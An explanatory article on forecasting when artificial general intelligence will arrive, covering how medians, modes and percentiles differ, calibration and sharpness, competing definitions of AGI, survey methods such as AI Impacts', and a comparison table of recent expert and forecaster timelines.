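# Forecasting AGI over 5, 20, 50 and 100 years: expert disagreement, wide probability bands and calibration

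## What an AGI timeline forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is someone's belief about when such a system will arrive. AI company executives, academic researchers, experienced forecasters and bloggers all publish timelines, and their dates differ by decades. Much of that gap reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because people reduce their uncertainty to a single year in different ways.

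### What "AGI in 2038" could mean

A forecaster who says "AGI in 2038" may mean that 2038 is the most likely single year, or that AGI has an even chance of arriving by then. She may also mean it as a warning that 2038 is the earliest date she takes seriously, though she expects AGI to arrive later.

One needs her cumulative probabilities to see how much the choice matters. A cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a given date. It can't fall as the date moves later, because if AGI has arrived by 2031, it has also arrived by 2046. Someone who gives 30% by 2031 and 25% by 2046 has therefore made a mistake.

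The table gives the cumulative probability of AGI within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years of October 2026 under each meaning of the sentence. It uses a curve invented for illustration, with a 5% chance that AGI never comes. If AGI does come, the wait is log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The rows differ only in the meaning of "2038".

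| "2038" is | By 2031 | By 2046 | By 2076 | By 2126 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the year of even chance | 20% | 68% | 89% | 94% | 2038 |
| the likeliest single year | 3% | 30% | 63% | 83% | 2061 |
| the earliest plausible year (10% chance by then) | 2% | 22% | 54% | 77% | 2071 |

A listener who takes the second claim for the first will overstate the chance of AGI within five years about sevenfold.

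People who mention an AGI timeline in conversation rarely say which number they mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that most people mean the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, because the forecasting sites and surveys that define their number mostly use that one. A commenter replied that they usually think of the most likely year, and that this tends to make timelines look shorter. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of experts by the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance.

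### Percentiles, the median and the mode

All these numbers come from the same curve, which gives the cumulative probability of AGI by each year. A percentile is the year in which that probability reaches a stated level, so the 25th percentile is the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving. The 50th percentile is the median. The 80% band runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the band and a 10% chance that it arrives after the band or never.

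In the first row of the table, the 80% band runs from the start of 2030 to 2083. It starts about nine years before the median and ends about forty-five years after it. Timelines tend to be lopsided in this way because AGI cannot arrive before today, while there is no limit to how late it can arrive. Statisticians call the stretched-out late side a long right tail.

The mode, or most likely single year, comes earlier than the median on such a curve. In the first row, the mode is at the end of 2030, eight years before the median, and the probability of AGI by then is only 15%. A forecaster can therefore consistently say that the end of 2030 is the most likely time for AGI and that she doesn't expect AGI by then.

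Within about a year, the 2027 date in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) served as a median, a mode and something like a 20th percentile. The scenario describes AI research automating itself during 2027, followed by superintelligence. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the date was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because moving the story would have been inconvenient. The other members had later medians, so the post suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning faster than four in five of the ways things could go.

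Many readers took *AI 2027* as a plain prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers for comparing the old mode with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a change of about two and a half years. Counting from 2027 overstates that change by a year.

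"Most likely" can also mislead because the most likely story is different from the most likely year. As Lifland explained in the AXRP interview, if a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). A story written this way therefore contains unusually few startling events.

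*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For readers who find this too probabilistic, it also gives a "modal scenario" with AGI in 2031. On a plain reading of the percentiles, 2031 can hardly be the most likely year, because a quarter of the probability falls between the writing of the post in 2026 and the end of 2027, while the next quarter is spread over seven years. It makes sense to treat 2031 as the date in a typical story and the percentiles as the forecast.

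### What the four horizons are for

The cumulative probabilities of AGI within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years show much more of a forecast's probability curve than any single year can. Counted from late 2026, these horizons end in 2031, 2046, 2076 and 2126, and each is relevant to different decisions.

The five-year figure matters for choices people are making now, such as whether a regulator has time for another round of consultation or whether a student should do a doctorate before taking a job in AI policy. Most people would plan as usual if the probability were 3%, but at 20% they would at least want a plan that still works if AGI arrives halfway through.

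Twenty years is long enough to found an institution and see it mature, or to train a generation of specialists, so the 2046 figure helps in judging whether such slow work will produce results in time. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, an Alignment Forum post whose writer thinks very early AGI fairly unlikely, argues that people should work on things that help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as things that help if it comes within 10. That argument is hard to assess from a median alone, because it depends on how much probability falls in each period.

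The 50-year and 100-year horizons fall on either side of the end of the century. Forecasts at these horizons inform few career plans, but they show whether the forecaster expects AGI this century and whether she thinks it may never be achieved.

Disagreement also varies with the horizon. The forecasters in the first two rows of the table have medians 23 years apart. Their probabilities of AGI differ by 17 percentage points for 2031 and 38 for 2046, but by only 11 for 2126. Two forecasters with very different medians may agree fairly closely about the next century as a whole and disagree only about the next few decades.

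### Why the total may stay below 100%

None of the rows reaches 100% by 2126, and a forecast doesn't have to. AGI might take longer than a century. It might also never come if, as the LessWrong post suggests, some other catastrophe strikes first or governments enforce a ban indefinitely. A forecaster who thinks either is possible should assign some probability to AGI never arriving.

If a forecast includes any chance that AGI never arrives, it has no average arrival date, because one of the outcomes being averaged has no date. A forecaster can still give a conditional average, counting only the outcomes in which AGI arrives, but should say so and state the chance of "never" beside it. The median still exists as long as the total probability of arrival exceeds 50%, and the 80% band has an end year only if that total reaches 90%.

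The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the forecast for the date was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, shortening them to "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance by about 2057. These figures are rough because the calculation multiplies medians taken across different people. Since the overall chance before 2100 is only 80%, the 90th percentile falls after 2100, if it exists at all.

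Low total probabilities used to be common even among people who worked on the problem. According to AI Futures Project's history of its members' views, in 2021 Lifland roughly shared a forecast of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, which left about a third for later or never.

A forecast date can also depend on other conditions that the date alone doesn't show. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation or a deliberate pause to slow development has to move those dates later before comparing them with an unconditional forecast.

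### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A clearly stated forecast can still be a poor one. The standard test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a weather forecasting method calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. A single dry day tells us almost nothing, since she expected about 30 of them. Similarly, out of many 80% bands, about eight in ten should contain the true value.

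AGI will arrive at most once, so there are no comparable cases to count when checking the forecast's probabilities, and most of the forecast may go unchecked for decades. Asking about four dates doesn't provide four independent tests, because one event can settle them all. If AGI arrives in 2030, the answer to all four is yes.

We may also learn very little from the first checkpoint. If October 2031 comes without AGI, the forecaster who gave 20% by 2031 will have put 80% on that outcome, and the one who gave 3% will have put 97% on it. That result would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.2, whereas AGI's arrival would have favoured the first by a factor of about seven. Cautious forecasters can therefore be mildly right for years without anyone learning whether their caution was sound, and a bold forecaster whose date passes without AGI hasn't been refuted unless she had put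 a lot of probability on AGI arriving by then.

Another weakness of calibration as a standard is that a forecaster can meet it by saying very little. "AGI will arrive some time in the next thousand years" may be very safe, but it is useless to a regulator or a student. Lifland made the same point about scenarios, arguing that vague claims are more likely to be true but specific ones have a value of their own even when each is unlikely. The thousand-year statement is also a stronger claim than it sounds if the probability is spread evenly over the period. The chances of AGI within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years are then 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%, which amounts to near certainty that AGI is more than a generation away.

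Statisticians use "sharpness", or informativeness, to mean how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argued in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, and they used a simulation to show why both are necessary. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number to represent the current weather, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the number and issued exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the number and issued the same wide curve every time, based on the long-run average.

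The usual check for calibration records the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If a forecaster is calibrated, the outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Both forecasters passed, but the climatological forecaster's 80% bands were about 40% wider than necessary and gave no information specific to the day ahead. A third forecaster's results looked like a pass to the eye, although every one of its forecasts was biased in one direction or another. The check therefore failed to separate good forecasters from poor ones even with 10,000 outcomes, and AGI forecasts can be checked against at most one.

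Scoring rules, formulas that grade a forecast once the outcome is known, reward both calibration and sharpness, but they also need outcomes. Sharpness can be measured from the forecast itself. A band from 2030 to 2083, for example, is more than fifty years wide. Readers may call that evasive or still too narrow, but whether the width is justified depends on calibration, which nobody can observe directly for AGI.

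## Defining the event and how it would be judged

Forecasters use "AGI" for events that could happen decades apart, so their dates differ partly because of their definitions. Comparing two forecasts requires checking whether they are about the same event and how anyone would know it had happened.

### Every task and every occupation

One survey produced two dates 69 years apart for what looks like the same event. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people who do it for a living, and at lower cost (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They also asked about full automation of labour, defined as when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions told respondents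 to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

An occupation is usually thought of as a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet researchers judged it less likely, both in 2023 and in earlier surveys. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that researchers in the 2016 survey put full automation 122 years away, also far later than HLMI.

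Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that respondents to the second question had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have read "occupations", but not "tasks", as including physical work, or answered about adoption despite being told not to. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people staying on in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or not thought carefully.

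Feasibility is easily confused with adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and its human authors checked it. The 69-year gap is better read as a sign of how much the wording affects the answers than as an estimate of the time between automating tasks and automating jobs.

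The initials HLMI also have more than one definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines that can collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. It took its list of tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Machines could meet this definition and still be unable to do, or too expensive to use for, thousands of the tasks that the 2023 definition includes.

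### Other thresholds in use

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same article instead describes a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the panel's dates refer to the first definition.

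The forecasting site Metaculus uses specific tests. In 2020 it opened the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which it later renamed *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system must pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for human-like conversation, and score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires the system to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and participants can exchange images and audio.

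Two other common thresholds are the ability to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs and the philosopher Toby Ord's "transformative AI". Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Event | What AI must do | Physical work? | Cost limit | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
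| Full automation of labour | Every occupation better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in each occupation | No | Five times human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass four tests | No | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Pass harder tests, including robotics | Yes | None | October 2032 |
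| Remote jobs | Be able to replace 99% of them | No | None stated | Varies by forecaster |
| Ord's transformative AI | Be able to take over; double the rate of progress | Not stated | None | 2038 (Ord's own median) |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. The rows can't be ranked from easy to hard, because a system might meet LEAP's standard without being able to build a model car, or build the car and still be unable to hold down an office job. 80,000 Hours considers the robotics condition in the "first general" question too strict for anyone interested in remote work or research, and the other conditions too lax, because none of them tests long projects or new scientific ideas.

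Forecasts also depend on the quality of work required. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends persist. But that projection is for "minimally sufficient" work on tasks chosen because a language model could attempt them, so it is compatible with LEAP's median of 2050 for systems that outperform nine professionals in ten across whole occupations.

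A single forecaster can give different dates for different milestones. AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which its charts label "AGI". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, so it would be wrong to report either date as a forecast of AGI.

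Still, differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with similar training who use the same definition and data often reach very different dates. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing 99% of remote jobs was 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organization Epoch AI, more recently gave 2045 for full automation of remote work. The last 1% of jobs might explain some of that 18-year gap, but hardly all of it.

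### Capability, deployment and social effect

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then comes into wide use in products and workplaces, and finally has measurable effects on productivity, employment or national security. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

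A company may keep a finished system to itself for legal or strategic reasons, or find that running it costs more than most buyers can pay. Once it is on sale, customers still have to reorganize their work around it before their output changes much. After US factories began adopting electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear.

AI may spread faster because software needs no new wiring, and a capable enough system could help deploy itself. Sarma and colleagues also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That is evidence of how quickly people will try a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a hospital or a bank can reorganize around one.

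The definitions in the table belong to different stages. HLMI requires only that the machines be feasible, so an unreleased system could qualify. LEAP's system must be on sale, and Metaculus dates the event from the first public description of the successful system. Ord's definition covers more than one stage, since the ability to take over is a capability and a doubled rate of progress is an effect. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities needs the earliest date, because a system can do harm before it is on sale. A ministry planning unemployment insurance can use a later date.

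### Whether a threshold has to be crisp

The usual advice is to forecast only events that strangers could check. The case for this advice became stronger once AI systems approached some of the vaguer definitions of AGI. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in late 2025, basically met that definition. Cotra and others disagreed, and waiting would not have settled the dispute because the model already existed.

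A bet between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage avoids much of this trouble because they don't have to agree on what AGI means to settle it. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges decides whether they can.

Ord faced the same demand for a precise definition in the comments under his essay on timelines. A reader objected that nobody could say when AI "could take over from humanity", or tell permanently unemployable people from those who were just out of work. Ord agreed that his milestones were vague and might be reached at different times, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose. He wants to know by when work on AI risk has to be finished. If he forecast when AI will replace 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how that date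 relates to his deadline. The date would also depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs, which are irrelevant to the danger and some of which people might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

Metaculus's "weakly general" question supports his point. Its tests are fairly easy to check, but they include the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and few people would base career plans on AI's progress at that. Ord's threshold is the ability to take over the world, which nobody can safely observe, so a forecast that uses it may never be scored. Vagueness also matters more at short range. Whether the threshold is 90% or 99% of remote jobs may make little difference to a forecast of AGI within 100 years, but it could decide the answer for one within five years.

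A forecaster who wants others to check her work therefore needs a crisp question. If she also wants the forecast to guide plans, she can add the second forecast Ord describes, for example that the danger he has in mind will arrive between two years before the crisp event and five years after it.

### Letting a panel decide

If no test captures the arrival of AGI, forecasters can predict whether a panel will later say it has arrived. This guarantees an answer and lets the organizers reward accuracy, but the forecast then depends partly on the panel's judgment. The probability of a "yes" is the chance that AGI arrives and the panel recognizes it, plus the chance that AGI doesn't arrive but the panel thinks it has.

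Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. She thinks the panel would have an 80% chance of recognizing it by then if it had arrived, and a 10% chance of wrongly announcing it if it hadn't. Her answer to the panel question should be 45% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). A second forecaster gives AGI only a 35% chance, but thinks the panel would certainly recognize it and would have a 15% chance of announcing it wrongly. That also gives about 45%, so the two publish nearly the same answer even though they disagree about AGI. Panellists may also take years to agree, which would delay the announcement, and the panel's membership may change in the meantime.

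Such answers are easy to misreport. In another LEAP question, experts estimated on average that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a probability, then, after criticism, reworded both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. An expected share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest a slower scenario, they would all give "rapid" almost no chance of being the most popular answer.

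If people disagree about whether a system has met Metaculus's "weakly general" criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. This is quicker than polling hundreds of people, but the author's choice of experts has a lot of influence in a close case.

### Pauses, wars and "never"

Forecasters must also state which futures their forecasts cover. In 2026, the AI Futures Project began to condition its forecasts on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the team admitted that it hadn't thought much about this and that some members had explicitly excluded them. Part of any change between its old and new dates may therefore come from a change in the question.

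An unconditional forecast covers every future, including those with a pause, a war or strict regulation. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036 if development continues at full speed and a 20% chance if it slows seriously, and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. Her unconditional forecast is 44% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%). If she publishes only the 60%, a reader who expects a treaty to slow development will think they disagree about the technology.

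Respondents to the HLMI survey had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which doesn't necessarily mean that AI research continues at full speed. The condition seems to exclude a world war, but it might not exclude a law limiting the size of AI training runs, since science as a whole could continue undisturbed. Respondents could therefore have made different assumptions without knowing it.

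Forecasters also need a way to express the view that AGI will never arrive. Grace and colleagues fitted each respondent's answers with a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times that always climbs towards 100%, so their method cannot assign any probability to HLMI never being reached. On Metaculus, a forecaster who thinks AGI will never come can only place that probability beyond the last date on the scale. One copy of the "weakly general" page shows 1.8% after the start of 2200, but this figure doesn't separate "never" from "in the 23rd century". LEAP asks separately for the chance of a "yes" before 2100, which is clearer, though a "no" could still mean either that AGI arrives later or that the panel is unconvinced.

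### Rewriting "AGI by 2040"

The phrase leaves almost all of this open, including whether 2040 itself counts. One version that two strangers could judge alike would be:

> By 31 December 2040, will a single AI system on general sale complete at least 90% of a fixed sample of 500 non-physical work tasks, each at least as well as the median US worker paid to do it in 2025, and at no greater cost?

It needs a few rules:

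- An auditor draws the tasks at random from a named edition of O\*NET and keeps the sample sealed, so that developers can't train for it.
- The auditor also records samples of the median workers' output and their costs now, while such workers are easy to find.
- For each task, three experienced workers compare the system's output with the recorded work without knowing which is which, and the majority decides.
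- Nobody may help the system after giving it its instructions.
- A named institute runs the test every year from 2030, and a named successor takes over if it closes.
- The forecast is unconditional. If a war or a ban prevents such a system, or nobody runs the test, the answer is "no".

The strangers can test these rules on awkward cases before either gives a probability. The answer is "no" if a company announces in November 2040 that it has an unreleased system that does everything, or if a system completes 89% of the tasks. A famous researcher's statement that AGI has arrived doesn't change the answer.

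Two forecasters can check their own answers by also estimating the probability of a harder version of the event. If the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional instead of the median worker, and nothing else changes, neither forecaster should give a higher probability than before.

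## What experts and forecasters say now

The medians in current AGI forecasts range from 2027 to 2098. A small team that studies how quickly AI could automate its own research gave the earliest, and published AI researchers gave the latest when asked about automating every occupation.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at AI Futures Project, a small team, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company has such a system when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

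The researchers' date comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the 2024 round in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation of labour by 2098.

AI company leaders mostly give early dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it could arrive in those years and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 his colleague Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

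The table gives the year by which each forecast reaches a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. Where a forecaster used other percentages, the cell shows them. A dash means people usually quote the forecast without that figure.

| Forecaster and date | Event | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody slows development | – | 2027 | – |
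| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 | – | 2195 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Superintelligence | 2028 | – | 2165 |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | – | 2026 or 2027 | 2030 ("almost certainly") |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor | – | 2028 (60%) | – |
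| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general" AI | – | October 2032 | – |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 |
| Erdil, about 2025 | Full automation of remote work | – | 2045 | – |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | – | 2047 | – |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
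| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | – | 2042 | – |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | – | 2098 | – |

Even forecasters with early medians leave a lot of room for later dates. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. Split by US presidential term, his forecast puts 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, yet his 80% band covers almost a century.

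A forecaster can give some probability to late dates without a detailed story about slow progress. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says his probability beyond 2045 comes mainly from a residual worry that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. He also wants to leave room for the smart people who think AI will develop like an ordinary technology.

Alexander separately forecasts how long it will take to go from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance of it taking under three years and a 50% chance of under ten. Adding ten years to his 2034 median suggests widespread replacement in the mid-2040s. This date is rough because the medians of two lopsided distributions don't add up exactly to the median of the total.

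The newest row in the table is the most contested. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates after METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks much of the change came late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

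In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam questions benchmark trends by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those trends implied. If that gap persists, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend will give dates that are too early.

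### How the researcher surveys work

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

Portfolio reports that the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. This probably makes the combined date later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this difference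 across the field.

Some researchers also refuse to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to the 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Most of the groups that Grace and colleagues compared responded at similar rates that year, which makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominates the results. But these rates could still be similar if sceptics declined more often than enthusiasts within every group.

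Each respondent is asked for the date of either HLMI or full automation, not both, as the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. So two random parts of the same sample, who ought to give similar answers, gave dates 56 years apart (2042 and 2098), but no individual necessarily contradicted herself.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts need judgment for both steps that *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes: fitting a continuous curve to each person's three answers, and then combining all the curves into one.

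The choice of curve matters most for people who never give a probability as high as 50%. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within ten years and a 30% chance within forty. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 84 years, and a log-normal curve after about 104. The median assigned to that person therefore depends on the analyst's choice of formula, even though the person may have no view about the next century.

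To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Here is how that works for three invented researchers whose own medians are 10, 20 and 100 years away, using the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year:

| | 10% after | 50% after | 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|
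| Researcher A | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Researcher B | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| Researcher C | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |
| Average of the three curves | 3 years | 23 years | 175 years |

The group's median is close to Researcher B's, but its 90% date is far later than B's because Researcher C strongly influences the tail. If C's median doubles to 200 years, the group's median moves by only two or three years, while its 90% date moves to almost 350 years away. The late end of a survey's band therefore depends mainly on its most sceptical respondents and doesn't represent the typical researcher's late date.

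The average band is also wide because each researcher is unsure and because the researchers disagree with one another. Even if each were certain of a different date, the average band would still be wide.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts gives some respondents three probabilities and asks by what year the chance of HLMI will reach each one. It gives others three future dates and asks for the chance of HLMI by each. A consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve with either question.

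Experts' answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues found that people asked for probabilities by fixed years imply later arrival than people asked for the years that match fixed probabilities. For example, a researcher might say 2046 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, but 35% when asked for the probability by 2046. The second answer puts her median later than 2046, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

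One plausible reason is that respondents infer from each question what a reasonable answer would be. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance implies that the probability will get that high, so someone who doubts this has no natural reply except a very distant date. The same person can easily answer 5% when asked for the probability within twenty years. With this second form, more people also give answers that never reach 50%, so their medians depend on the curve fitted to those answers.

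The published median combines both halves of the sample, so it is later than the median for the half asked to name a year and earlier than the median for the other half. The survey is still useful, but a difference of a few years between two surveys deserves little attention unless respondents were asked the question in the same way.

Some questions are much less sensitive to wording. In its *FAQ* responding to criticism of the survey, AI Impacts points out that it asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. For timelines, however, replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved the latest date by 56 years, about three times the 19-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

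### How the medians have moved

The first widely cited survey gave an earlier date than the ones that followed it. Müller and Bostrom ran that survey in 2012 and 2013, long before the latest posting of their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

| Survey taken | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years away |
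|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | About 27–38 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
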